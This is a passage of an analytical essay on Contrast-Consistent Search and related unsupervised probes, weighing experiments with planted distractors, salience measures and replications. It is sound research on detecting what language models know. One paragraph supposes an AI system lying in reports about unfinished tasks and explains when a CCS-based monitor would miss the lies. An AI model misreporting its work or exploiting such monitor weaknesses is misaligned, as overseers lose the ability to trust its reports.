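Farquhar and colleagues conceded that a real dataset was unlikely to contain anything as drastic as the banana and shed endings, which are unrelated to the rest of the text. Their second distractor at least concerns the same subject as the question. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. The review is followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The question "What do you think?" comes next, and the text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

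On Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups, as they had with the random words, so in this respect the failure was more complete. In the plot of the activations, the texts divided first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the review's sentiment.

The experimenters also repeated the test on other layers of Chinchilla, in case the result was specific to the layer they had chosen, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion in all of them. Results were similar on BoolQ and DBpedia, and with T5-11B.

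One statement of Alice's opinion was too weak to show the effect in T5-FLAN-XXL, so Farquhar and colleagues used five in the main test on this model, adding sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive" and "She is sure you also think it is positive". Even with five, only some of its CCS runs tracked Alice's opinion. When they varied the number of statements from none to seven, one was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several before the methods tracked Alice's opinion. They suspected that instruction tuning had made the model more robust, though they tested only one instruction-tuned model.

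This limits how far the result applies to the models people use, most of which have had instruction training. A prompt in which an expert states the same opinion five times is also very unlike anything a user would write by accident. But T5-FLAN-XXL is a small model by later standards, and the experiment shows that its resistance has a limit.

It is also unclear what the probes had learned. Farquhar and colleagues presented the result as a probe that detects the opinion of a simulated character, but they admitted in a footnote that they did not know this. The probe might only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word. If Alice says "positive", the text that ends in "positive" both agrees with her and repeats her word, while the text that ends in "negative" does neither. If she says "negative", the reverse is true. A probe for Alice's belief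 and a probe for a repeated word would therefore give matching scores on every text in the dataset.

The repetition test does not show whether the result comes from Alice's opinion or from word matching, because each added sentence makes her opinion more emphatic and also repeats the word that the final answer can match. The BoolQ test is slightly different, since Alice's word is "true" and the answer is "True", but a capital letter is unlikely to stop a model from recognising the same word. The paper does not include an experiment that would have distinguished the two explanations, such as one in which Alice calls a film "a waste of an evening" and the answer is "negative".

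In the interview with Filan, Varma raised a third possibility, that the probe may track the word the model is about to predict. The prompt nudges the model to finish the text in Alice's voice, and when everyone copies Alice, the most likely word after "I think it is" is the one she used. Varma regarded this as a general limitation of experiments on CCS, because it is always uncertain whether a probe has found something the model represents about the question or only the next word. He said one could be confident that it had found more than the next word only if the probe beat the model's own direct answers by a wide margin.

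The replication by Laurito and colleagues also recorded the six models' direct answers, which offer some evidence on this last explanation. If a model only repeated Alice's randomly chosen opinion, its accuracy on the reviews would fall to 50%. Phi-3, the most accurate of the six, went from 93% without Alice's opinion to 92% with it, and Mistral-7B went from 68% to 59%. Three others were at or near 50% or 60% in both conditions, and Phi-2 improved from 54% to 68%. The prompt did not consistently make these models repeat Alice's opinion, although Chinchilla might have behaved differently.

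Alice also had less influence on the probes in the replication. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on the sentiment, against 68% for PCA and 85% for the labelled probe. Most CCS runs were at chance. Alice's opinion had disrupted them, but only a few had followed it, so most must have found something else. On the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less strongly than in the 2023 paper.

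Whether the probe matches words or tracks Alice's views, the experiment is evidence that CCS does not reliably find the truth. It provides little support for the more interesting claim that such methods may find a character's beliefs instead of the model's own, because that claim depends on which explanation is correct.

### Alice the anti-capitalist

The third experiment removes the matching word. Its modified prompt has the same introduction for every question and never states Alice's opinion on the final text, so any distractor the probe finds must come from the model's reading of the text rather than from a word that varies between prompts.

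The task is to choose the topic of a short text from DBpedia. The prompt first shows Alice answering three examples, one about an album and then two about companies. In the default prompt, she answers all three correctly. In the modified prompt, she answers the album example correctly and both company examples incorrectly. The modified prompt includes an explanation that she is an anti-capitalist and avoids saying "company" even when it would be the usual answer. The test text follows, and the contrast pair consists of Alice answering "Choice 1" and Alice answering "Choice 2".

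Farquhar and colleagues called this an implicit opinion, and it is implicit in that Alice has not yet spoken about the test text. It is not very subtle, because the last sentence before the test question is a statement that she will again not say "company" in the next example.

The experimenters had to change the usual scoring in two ways. Alice agrees with the correct answer on every topic except companies, so she would rarely be wrong if companies made up only one fourteenth of the texts. They therefore used a set in which half the texts were about companies. They also used only the other topics to decide which side of the probe counted as correct. A probe that follows Alice should then score close to 100% on the other topics and close to 0% on companies, while a probe that finds the correct topic should score close to 100% on both. A probe that merely breaks down on companies would score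 about 50% there.

With the default prompt, the methods did well on both kinds of text. With the modified prompt on Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes matched Alice's answers on companies, and the rest gave the correct ones. All of them did relatively well on the other topics. The low scores on companies are hard to explain as ordinary failure, because a probe that had failed to learn the task would not be right about albums but consistently wrong about companies.

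PCA and k-means were much less affected and kept a high accuracy on companies, so they passed the paper's test. This reverses the pattern of the first experiment, in which PCA and k-means had followed the added word and many CCS runs had not. Despite this, Farquhar and colleagues argued that the two methods were still sensitive to the modified prompt, because the activations now formed four clear clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company, and a method could have split the texts either way.

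The right answer is also debatable. The completed text reports that Alice says "Choice 1", and according to the prompt she does say the wrong thing about companies. A probe that follows her is arguably judging the truth of that sentence correctly. Farquhar and colleagues scored it against the topic because they wanted to know whether the methods recover facts that a misleading speaker conceals.

The other two models did not show the effect. T5-FLAN-XXL had high accuracy on companies and on other topics under both prompts. The experimenters suspected that repeating Alice's views would change this, as it had in the second experiment, but they did not test it. On T5-11B, CCS got about 60% on the other topics and much more on companies, again under both prompts. The experimenters concluded that the probe had mostly learned whether a text was about a company and could not tell the other thirteen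 topics apart. Alice's views did not cause this, but the experimenters had made half of the texts about companies only to make her effect visible, and that had probably made "company" a prominent feature.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on any of the three models they tried. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes had high accuracy on all kinds of text and a few were at chance, but none came close to 0% on company texts, the accuracy a probe that followed Alice would have. PCA classified every text correctly. Laurito and colleagues thought model size was the most likely reason, since Mistral-7B is much smaller than Chinchilla and might not represent Alice's attitude as cleanly as it represents the correct choice.

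Their own appendix makes this explanation less straightforward. It contains the accuracy of the three models' direct answers to the same prompts, measured against the correct topic:

| Model | Companies, default Alice | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, default Alice | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
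| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

The small models clearly picked up the rule about companies. Llama-3-8B chose the wrong topic for 83% of the company texts, up from 3%. Phi-2's accuracy fell a lot on companies and a little elsewhere, as one would expect from a model imitating Alice. The other two models also became much worse on topics Alice had no objection to, so their answers reflect some confusion as well as imitation.

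Mistral-7B's answers were often wrong, while the probes trained on its activations were mostly right. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for this situation. The Mistral result does not refute the 2023 result, because a larger model may well represent Alice's attitude more strongly, and nobody has run the replication on a model of Chinchilla's size. But it means that the evidence for a probe that tracks a character's implied views comes from about half of the runs of one method on one model and one dataset.

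### A political experiment without a clear result

The 2023 team also tried to get a similar effect without inventing a character. They wrote a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. If CCS finds the beliefs of whoever seems to have written the text, its probes should have classified the propositions as a person with that stance would, with the same mistakes.

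The experiment was inconclusive. The team got many probes that disagreed with one another and had low accuracy, and could not show that any of them tracked the political group's beliefs. The experiment also did not show that CCS had found the truth, since the probes did badly at identifying the truth too. Varma told Filan that the team had tried many times to produce more interesting failures of CCS, and that a number of these attempts ended in probes that seemed random.

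All the researchers became less confident in their hypothesis, though most still thought it 90 to 95% likely to be correct and one put it at 75%. Their argument about simulated beliefs had relied heavily on cases of this sort, because representing what different political groups believe should help a model predict text from the internet. The experiments that worked had used a character whose opinion was stated in the prompt.

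A political feature can displace the one that researchers want. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that most such methods sorted a set of political statements by their leaning even when the prompt specified something else. But a statement's leaning is a property of the text, so a probe can detect it without representing what anyone believes.

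## Whether these methods simply follow the most salient feature

Farquhar and colleagues explained all these results by arguing that the methods find whichever feature is most salient. Burns and colleagues had already described truth as a salient feature, because CCS often worked with very few contrast pairs, sometimes only one, and because PCA found the answers nearly as well. They considered this good news. Both papers treat salience as important, but they differ over how often truth is the most salient feature. Settling this requires a measure of salience that does not depend on what the methods find.

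### Measuring salience

One measure of a feature's salience uses the difference between the two halves of each question's contrast pair after normalisation. This difference is a list of up to several thousand numbers that vary from question to question, and the feature's salience is the share of this variation that it accounts for. For the added words, one would average the differences over the shed questions and over the banana questions, calculate how much variation would remain if every question had its group's average, and divide that by the total variation.

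In an invented example, each difference has only two numbers. The first is +1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The second is +2 when the prompt ends in "Shed" and −2 when it ends in "Banana". If all four combinations are equally common, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, so truth accounts for 20% of the variation and the distractor for 80%. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most. The variance along a direction at an angle θ from the truth axis is cos²θ + 4 sin²θ, which is largest at 90°, along the distractor axis. PCA therefore separates "Shed" prompts from "Banana" prompts and gets the correct answer half the time.

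If the second number shrinks to ±0.5, its variance falls to 0.25, truth accounts for 80% of the variation, and PCA answers every question correctly. The truth feature is unchanged, but PCA switches abruptly from one feature to the other when the distractor's variance passes 1.

Salience in this sense also depends on which questions are in the dataset. If 95% of the correct answers were yes, the variance of the truth number would fall from 1 to 0.19, and PCA would follow even the weak distractor. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed this kind of problem in CCS and related methods, and noted that the 2022 experiments had used only balanced training sets. But the arithmetic does not predict every case. Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on school maths problems with only correct solutions or only incorrect ones, and normalisation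 should remove the truth feature in both cases. The methods did get significantly worse with only correct solutions, but the researchers were surprised to find that with only incorrect ones they did as well as on balanced data or better.

### Why CCS runs end in different places

On the invented data, PCA has one solution, but CCS has at least two. Suppose the activations for the "Yes" text are half of each difference, and those for the "No" text are the same numbers with opposite signs. A shed question whose answer is yes then has the activations (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). A probe that puts a weight of 10 on the first number and ignores the second gets sums of 5 and −5, which give scores of 0.993 and 0.007. A probe that puts a weight of 5 on the second number and ignores the first gets the same scores. Both probes therefore have the same tiny loss, although the first follows the truth and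 the second follows the added word. A larger weight makes up for a weaker feature, and Farquhar and colleagues trained their probes without any penalty on large weights.

A probe that uses both numbers with those weights does much worse. When the two features point to opposite answers, its sums are zero and it scores both texts 0.5. This happens for half the questions, so the average loss is about 0.125. Training moves a probe away from this barrier, and the probe stays on the side where it started. That side depends on which feature contributes more to the sums under the random starting weights. If every starting direction is equally likely, the outcomes are as follows.

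| Distractor in the difference | Truth's share of variation | PCA follows | CCS runs that follow truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 20% | distractor | about 30% |
| ±1 | 50% | neither reliably | 50% |
| ±0.5 | 80% | truth | about 70% |

In this example, PCA always finds the feature that varies more, while CCS finds either feature at random, with odds that favour the same one. This would explain why CCS runs on the same data can split into groups. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss, which would remove much of the randomness. If all runs stop with weights of about the same size, those that follow the stronger feature have a lower loss. With a weight of 5 and a distractor of ±2, the loss is 0.00004 for the distractor and 0.006 for truth. Keeping the run with the lowest loss would then make CCS find the same feature as PCA.

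Real activations have many more than two directions, so some runs may follow neither feature, as many did in the banana and shed experiment. Runs often agree when nobody has planted a distractor. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger compared the directions of probes from ten random starts and found them fairly similar on the datasets that the models could solve. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) measured this similarity with the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. CCS probes from different starts had an average cosine of 0.78, but only 0.53 for the model GPT-Neo, on which CCS was also close to guessing, with an accuracy of 55%.

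The invented example also suggests another reading of Roger's finding that untrained probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. An untrained probe's answers match those of whichever feature contributes most to its random sum, so its accuracy is a rough measure of how salient that feature is. In reply to Roger, Burns similarly took the success of random probes as further evidence that accurate directions can be quite salient.

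### How much the consistency term contributes

If CCS mainly follows salience, its consistency term should matter little. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out, earlier in 2023, that PCA on contrast pairs was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the 2022 experiments. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning.

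That ratio overstates how close PCA came to CCS, because by the same calculation a coin toss would be 70% as effective as CCS. Counting only accuracy above 50%, PCA still achieved about 95% of CCS's gain. Burns and colleagues also tried a third method, which searches for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. It scored 70.2%, almost the same as PCA. On T0, which the averages leave out, PCA scored 65.3% and CCS 77.6%, but the clustering method scored 79.0%, so the T0 results do not favour the consistency term either.

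Fry and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets with activations from three models. PCA averaged 73.1%, CCS 71.1%, random probes 63.9% and labelled probes 86.7%. Although PCA and CCS had similar accuracies, they found different directions, with an average cosine of only 0.17. Two probes can point in different directions and still give the same answers, as Burns had argued about Roger's twenty probes at right angles to one another. Roger also found that removing a single direction from the activations, the one joining the average true text to the average false text, reduced even labelled probes to chance accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. A commenter replied with an algebraic argument that one should expect such a direction whenever a linear probe can read a feature well and the data are not too irregular, so finding one is little evidence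 of how many truth-like features there are.

Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer, which is a more direct test than comparing their directions. In every case they tested, the two methods agreed more often than unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. For example, two unrelated methods that are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.3 when both are wrong). Farquhar and colleagues took the higher agreement as support for Emmons and as a reason to expect that future methods with different motivations would fail in similar ways.

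This is a weak test for two methods that read the same activations. Both will tend to fail on questions that the model represents poorly, so some extra agreement is likely even if they work differently. A comparison with the agreement between PCA and a labelled probe would have been more informative.

The best evidence against the consistency term comes from Schouten and Bloem, who removed each term of the loss in turn. They did this on Llama-2-7b with the five datasets on which CCS had worked well, using 30 random starts:

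| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term barely changed accuracy on most datasets, though on some it made accuracy vary more between runs. Accuracy fell by roughly 30 points without the confidence term. That term rules out a constant answer of 0.5, and it also makes a probe favour directions along which the activations vary a lot, since the spread makes it easier to get scores near 0 or 1. Probes that Schouten and Bloem trained on confidence alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while those trained on consistency alone hardly pointed towards the main components.

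PCA also rewards consistency, however, though nobody designed it to. Schouten and Bloem use an identity that they credit to Nora Belrose and others:

Var(x⁺ − x⁻) = Var(x⁺) + Var(x⁻) − 2 Cov(x⁺, x⁻)

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations of the two texts along one direction. The first two terms are large when the activations spread widely, much as the confidence term requires. The last term, the covariance, makes the total larger when the two halves of a pair move in opposite directions, which is close to what the consistency term requires. Taking the difference within each pair already builds in some of the consistency structure, although Farquhar and colleagues wrote that PCA ignores it entirely. The similar results of PCA and CCS therefore show that the CCS loss often adds little to what the difference captures, not that consistency is useless.

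CCS sometimes does much better than PCA. The ablation in the table used activations at the answer word. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after it, PCA fell to 56% on number comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS run got 92%, 98% and 93%. PCA had probably found a direction along which the activations varied greatly but the two halves of a pair did not reliably move in opposite directions. The second component tracked truth for cities and Amazon reviews, and the fourth did for number comparisons. Schouten and Bloem's own method, which uses only the covariance part of the identity, got 93%, 99% and 93%, almost the same as CCS.

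For CCS, variation in the difference is only a first approximation to salience. A better measure would count only variation in which the two halves move in opposite directions. Fry and colleagues independently reached a similar description. They trained probes to maximise the spread between the two halves while keeping the midpoint between them as constant as possible. With a suitable balance between the two aims, their directions had an average cosine of 0.63 with those of CCS, much higher than PCA's. In this account, PCA is the extreme case that gives the midpoint no weight. Probes with a different balance were about 4 points more accurate than CCS, but choosing that balance required labels.

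### The risk of circularity

Farquhar and colleagues do not define prominence precisely. In discussing their theorems, they describe the most prominent feature as the one "favoured by inductive biases", meaning the one that training tends to produce. On that reading, whatever CCS found would count as the most prominent feature, so the claim that CCS finds the most prominent feature could never be false and would not help anyone predict what CCS will find on a new dataset.

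Some studies have inferred a feature's salience from how well the methods find it. On DBpedia with T5-11B, a probe trained on labels could tell the topics apart but the unsupervised methods were at chance, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that the topic was perhaps not salient enough. Their evidence for this was that the methods had failed. Canavan and colleagues likewise inferred from the size of the failures that a character's agreement with a solution was more salient than its punctuation or tense, though they called this a hypothesis.

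If salience is measured by variance, PCA follows the most salient feature by definition, since it finds the direction of greatest variance. The empirical finding is that this direction often corresponded to the distractor. For CCS, the claim that it follows the most salient feature could be false if salience is measured independently of the CCS results.

Researchers can measure salience in several ways that don't depend on the probe's result. The plots in the 2023 paper show how the activations divide before anyone trains a probe. They are an informal version of the variance measure, though they can reveal only the features the researchers chose to colour the points by. The 2023 team also varied the distractor's strength by repeating Alice's opinion, which is another independent test because they set the strength before seeing the result.

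The most systematic measure comes from Schouten and Bloem. Their method gives each direction a number, called an eigenvalue, for how strongly the two halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, a single feature dominates. On Amazon reviews the first eigenvalue was clearly the largest, and CCS gave almost the same accuracy from every set of starting weights. On SNLI, a dataset of inferences between sentences, the eigenvalues were much closer together and CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. They report the same pattern across their nine datasets, and it fits the invented example, in which starting weights matter most when two features are about equally strong. However, they made the comparison by eye, on one layer of one model. Similar eigenvalues also don't identify the competing features, so someone has to examine the examples at each end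 of a direction to find out what it separates.

Wen and colleagues tested a prediction about salience with a different kind of unsupervised method, which has a language model label a dataset so that the labels are consistent and predict one another. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. As they had predicted, the method did no better than guessing. But by "salient" they meant that the model connects a concept with the task it has been given. A model can easily detect the word "sun", so this result concerns how the model interprets "better" rather than how much of the activations' variation a feature accounts for.

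The anti-capitalist experiment is the clearest evidence against the simple claim that these methods follow the most salient feature. PCA still found the correct topic, so topic was the most salient feature as measured by variance, yet many CCS runs on the same activations followed Alice. Similarly, in the DBpedia test with added words, some CCS runs found the added word although it ranked only second in variance.

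These cases are consistent with a weaker version of the thesis, that more CCS runs find the more salient feature but some still find the less salient one. This version doesn't explain the banana and shed runs that found neither feature, because nobody knows what those probes detect and so nobody can measure how salient it is.

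## The charge that the distractors were contrived

If CCS and PCA tend to follow the most salient feature, their users need to worry only when something other than truth is that salient in their own data. The planted distractors cannot show how common this is, because the experimenters put them there. A defender of CCS could go further and argue that users can learn nothing from the experiments at all. The argument has three premises:

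- Farquhar and colleagues wrote the distractors into the prompts themselves.
- The texts on which anyone would want to use CCS contain nothing like them.
- When a method fails on inputs outside its intended use, the failure is no evidence about how it performs within that use.

Nobody disputes that the experimenters planted the distractors, so the argument depends on claims about real texts and about what artificial tests can show.

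A weaker charge makes neither of those claims. It accepts that the methods can fail in the way the experiments showed and objects only that the experiments do not show how often this happens. One failure on unaltered data would refute the claim that real texts contain nothing like the planted distractors, but it would hardly answer the weaker charge, because a single case gives almost no information about how often the methods fail.

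### Who has made it

Nobody seems to have published the charge in full. Farquhar and colleagues thank Burns, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts, but neither he nor his co-authors seem to have published a reply to the finished paper.

The closest thing to a defence from Burns is about a year older than the paper. R. Huben had suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. Huben raised a doubt about such features with Burns by email and quoted his reply in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022). Burns wrote that, empirically, the method seemed to work "rather than finding some weirder features", which satisfied Huben. This is an early form of the claim that odd features do not get in the way on ordinary data, but Burns was responding to a hypothetical worry, not to an experiment in which CCS had found such a feature.

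Others questioned the 2023 results for reasons other than artificiality. Marks doubted that some of the results were possible until his own experiments changed his mind. A commenter on the team's announcement of the paper thought Chinchilla was the wrong kind of model to study. In the interview with Varma, Filan suggested in support of CCS that most of what a sentence conveys is the proposition it states, and that a model has a reason to keep track of whether that proposition is true. For example, someone who is wrong about whether cats are mammals is likely to go on to say more false things.

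Varma accepted part of this. He said one might well hope that, for simple statements, truth is the feature with the largest magnitude in the activations. His doubts concerned texts in which the model must also track what other people believe. The concession is substantial because simple statements and questions make up much of the data on which researchers have tested CCS. The charge is therefore a fairly natural one for a defender of CCS to make, though no particular person is known to hold it.

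### What the critics concede

The experimenters made several of the defender's points themselves. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that a real dataset was "unlikely" to contain "such a drastic feature" as the endings "Banana" and "Shed". They called the experiment with Alice's stated opinion more realistic but "still rather artificial", because they did not expect real datasets to contain such a clear yes-or-no feature in the wording of the text. They also expected that future methods could avoid "the most trivial distractors like banana/shed". When they announced the paper, they called adding the words an "obviously pretty heavy-handed" intervention and thought it plausible that nobody using CCS to detect deception would insert random distractors.

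Varma was blunter in the interview with Filan, calling the banana result "just something weird" and saying "it's breaking because we put some nonsense in there". But he did not conclude that the result was irrelevant. He saw a spectrum from nonsense words to the beliefs of a particular character. In between, he expected features that help a model predict the world but do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a belief, and he did not expect more powerful models to have fewer of them.

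The commenter also argued that a base model, one trained only to continue text, has no consistent speaker whose knowledge anyone could extract. One of the researchers answered that the team had used Chinchilla for mundane technical and organisational reasons, and that if they repeated the project they would compare the base and fine-tuned versions of a newer model. He called the lack of models trained to act as agents "a significant limitation of our experimental results", though he did not think it changed the conceptual points much.

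### The best case for the charge

The concessions show that the prompts were artificial. The charge is stronger if the artificial parts of the design also explain why the methods failed, and some of them probably do.

The even split between "Banana" and "Shed" is one example, because it gives the distractor the most variance. The model reads each text separately, so the split does not affect how strongly it represents the word in any one text, but PCA depends on variation across the whole dataset. If a share *f* of the prompts contains one word and the rest contain the other, the distractor's variance is 4*f*(1 − *f*) times its variance under an even split. In the invented example with a distractor of ±2 and a truth feature of ±1, the distractor starts with a variance of 4 and truth with 1. The table shows what happens as the split becomes uneven, as long as the correct answers stay balanced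 and unrelated to the word.

| Prompts with the commoner word | Variance of the distractor | Variance of truth | PCA follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 | distractor |
| 80% | 2.56 | 1 | distractor |
| 90% | 1.44 | 1 | distractor |
| 95% | 0.76 | 1 | truth |
| 99% | 0.16 | 1 | truth |

A distractor with four times the variance of truth at an even split can still dominate until about 93% of the prompts contain the more common word. It would not dominate if the less common word appeared in only one prompt in twenty. A real dataset in which a few texts end oddly would therefore not reproduce the banana result, but one that happens to divide into two large groups might.

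The distractors were also unusually clean. When Marks questioned the results, he said he had plotted the activations for many sets of true and false statements and had never noticed such a pattern, though none of his datasets had so clean a distractor. Shah agreed that cleanness mattered, because otherwise PCA might pick up other sources of variation. He was explaining why the pattern appears in only some plots, but the remark applies equally to PCA as a method for finding answers. Marks's city statements also suggest this, since the XOR of "Alice" and "not" varied too little there for PCA to have chosen it.

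The effect also weakened as the distractors became more natural. Alice's stated opinion misled all three methods on Chinchilla, her implied opinion misled only some of the CCS runs, and the political statements, which were closest to ordinary text, produced no clear result. This pattern would fit the view that the methods fail only with strong distractors, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

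Finally, the methods did well on the default IMDb prompts, so adding the distractor caused the failure. This also answers a possible complaint that the 2023 team had not run the methods properly, for example because they used a single wording for each dataset where Burns and colleagues had used about nine. When the team tested several wordings on default prompts, they found no major effect. But if the methods do well until someone adds a distractor, a defender can reasonably ask why anyone who leaves the prompts alone should worry.

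This support is less solid than it looks, because it depends on the default prompts being normal. Both teams used the datasets from the 2022 paper, which consist of film reviews and passages inserted into templates such as "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is". Few people would write such prompts except to test a model. Marks considered these datasets "especially awful" for studying these questions and built his own. The default results also varied. On BoolQ, the methods' accuracy was not high even without a distractor, so "it works until someone interferes" describes IMDb better than the experiments as a whole.

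### Whether a counterexample has to be realistic

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they "refute" the central claims of the 2022 paper, and even an artificial counterexample is enough to refute some of them. The claim that minimising the CCS loss yields truth, for example, is false if one low-loss probe yields something else. The theorems had already shown that such probes exist on paper. The experiments with planted distractors showed that a real model represents such a feature, that a linear probe can read it, and that ordinary training sometimes selects it. An artificial feature is better than a natural one for this purpose because the experimenters know exactly what it is and can measure how closely the probe follows it.

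The banana experiment also counts against the assumption that normalisation leaves only the truth of the text, however artificial the word is, because the subtraction works the same way on every feature.

But Burns and colleagues had claimed only that "few" other features were likely to be consistent in the way truth is, and two or three counterexamples do not refute that. Many more could be built, since Laurito and colleagues got the banana result with randomly chosen pairs of words, and a list of 1,000 nouns contains 499,500 pairs. But each pair matters only in a dataset whose prompts contain it, much as Burns had argued that Bill Gates's opinion is of little use to a model unless the prompt mentions him. In any one dataset, the planted feature adds a single candidate, which someone following Burns's plan of listing the candidates could find and rule out.

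The team was more cautious on this point in its announcement than in the paper. It gave conceptual reasons for doubting that there are only a few candidate features, mainly that models may simulate the beliefs of many people, but said that it did not have "solid empirical evidence it is wrong". The counterexamples therefore refute the inference that a feature with a low loss must represent truth, without refuting the claim that an ordinary dataset contains only a handful of consistent features.

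The experiments with contrived distractors do change what one should conclude from the cases in which CCS worked. When CCS finds the sentiment of unaltered film reviews, one explanation is that its loss picks out truth, in which case one might expect it to work on questions that nobody can answer. Another is that sentiment happens to be the most salient feature of a film review, in which case success on reviews is a poor guide to what CCS will find elsewhere. Both explanations predict the same result on the default prompts, so testing more of them cannot decide between the two. The experimenters needed prompts in which truth was not the most salient feature, and the easiest way to get them was to write them. Failures on these artificial inputs matter for ordinary use mainly because they show why the method succeeds on ordinary inputs, which a user needs to know before relying on it for new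 ones.

The premise also requires that the planted prompts lie outside the method's intended use, which is doubtful for Alice's opinion. Varma acknowledged to Filan that the team had designed many of the prompts to nudge the model towards a false answer, but added that CCS had been presented as a way to recover the truth when a model's outputs are misleading. Burns and colleagues had tested that claim in a similar way, by putting absurd answers before each question, and those prompts are no more natural than Alice's. A defender who dismisses the Alice experiments as contrived would also have to dismiss this 2022 experiment, the one closest to the method's purpose. The reply doesn't cover the banana experiment, because an irrelevant noun at the end of a review doesn't mislead the model.

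We might also expect to find an opinion about the question in the texts that matter. Suppose an AI system writes a report on its own work, and a supervisor uses CCS to check whether each task is really complete. The system will say whether it finished each task, so every prompt will contain a stated opinion, as in the Alice experiment. Whether this opinion acts as a distractor depends on how much it varies. If the system claims success on every task, the opinion is constant and normalisation removes it along with the answer word. If it claims success on 95% of them, the opinion varies little and may be too weak to matter. If it admits failure on a third of the tasks and lies about some of the others, the opinion varies a lot, and a method that follows it will be wrong where the system lied. This distractor would arise without anyone planting it, but experiments would be needed to show whether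 CCS follows it.

### Whether users would know what is in their data

Anyone who claims that real texts contain nothing like the planted distractors assumes that people could detect such features. The 2023 team answered that users do not always know when a distractor is present, because it could be a subtle pattern they have not noticed. Their example was a set of questions that all begin with either "What" or "Why".

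A pattern already in the data, such as the first word of each question, can have the same form as the added words. If each prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, a low-loss probe could classify every answer to a "What" question as correct and every answer to a "Why" question as wrong. Someone skimming the data would notice nothing unusual, because questions often begin with these words.

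Careful researchers do run into regularities of this kind. Marks built his city statements to be simple and clean, and still had to account for China's disproportionate number of large cities. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that statements containing "China" are more likely to be true. The 2023 team probably created a distractor by accident when they made half of the topic texts about companies, and the probes on T5-11B learned mostly to recognise companies.

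The team also described a kind of pattern that careful reading would not catch. People may describe what they want to find in words that contain a conceptual mistake they are unaware of, and CCS may then detect a feature that corresponds to the mistake. The team gave no example, and it is hard to see how to test for this.

The reply proves that a user cannot rule out a distractor by looking at the data and finding nothing strange, but not that typical datasets contain a distractor strong enough to displace truth. Some evidence suggests that a pattern like "What" and "Why" would be weaker than the planted ones. "Banana" and "Shed" came at the end of the prompt, where the experimenters read the activations, while the first word of a question may be hundreds of tokens earlier. In the city statements, the name also came first, and its XOR with "not" was not prominent at the final full stop. Those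 statements were short, though, so the result may not carry over to long prompts. To find out, someone would have to measure how much of the variation in the contrast differences in unaltered datasets comes from such patterns and how much from the correct answer.

### Whether anyone would notice the failure

Everything known about the planted distractors comes from comparing the probes' answers with correct labels. In a 2024 talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Varma explained that researchers want unsupervised methods because they have no labels for the higher-risk cases that concern them most. If CCS followed a distractor in one of those cases, nobody could compare its answers with the right ones.

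The method's own outputs would not reveal the failure. A probe that tracks "What" and "Why" has a low loss, gives confident answers and classifies about half the questions as "yes", as a probe that tracks truth would on a balanced dataset. Disagreement between runs from different random starts might warn users, but when a distractor is much more salient than truth, the runs may all agree and all be wrong, as happened with Alice's stated opinion on Chinchilla.

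A user could, however, include some questions, say 20, whose answers are known. A probe that follows a feature unrelated to the truth will get about 10 right. It has only about a 1% chance of getting 16 or more, even if the user scores it in whichever direction gives the higher score. This test would catch the banana probe almost every time, as long as the added words also appeared in the test questions. It would also catch the probe that follows Alice's randomly assigned opinions.

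The test would not catch a distractor that usually agrees with the truth on questions people can check. Suppose Alice were a real expert who was right about 95% of such questions. A probe that follows her would get 16 or more of the 20 right more than 99% of the time and would pass the test. Her opinions on harder questions might be no better than guesses, and the probe would repeat them. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 poses the same problem.

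In this respect, the artificial design favoured the method. The experimenters assigned the distractors at random so that they could tell which feature a probe had learned, and a random distractor is the easiest kind to expose with a few labels. Natural distractors are more likely to be correlated with the truth, because what experts say, what most people believe and what sounds plausible are all right fairly often. On easy questions, following them gives mostly correct answers, so they do less damage but are harder to detect. The planted distractors probably exaggerate how badly the methods would do on an ordinary dataset, but they also make the failure look easier to spot than it would be.

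A method's failures would be hard to see without labels, which is a reason to demand more evidence before trusting it. But the lack of labels is not evidence that those failures occur, and a defender could make the same point about any unsupervised method.

### How often it happens

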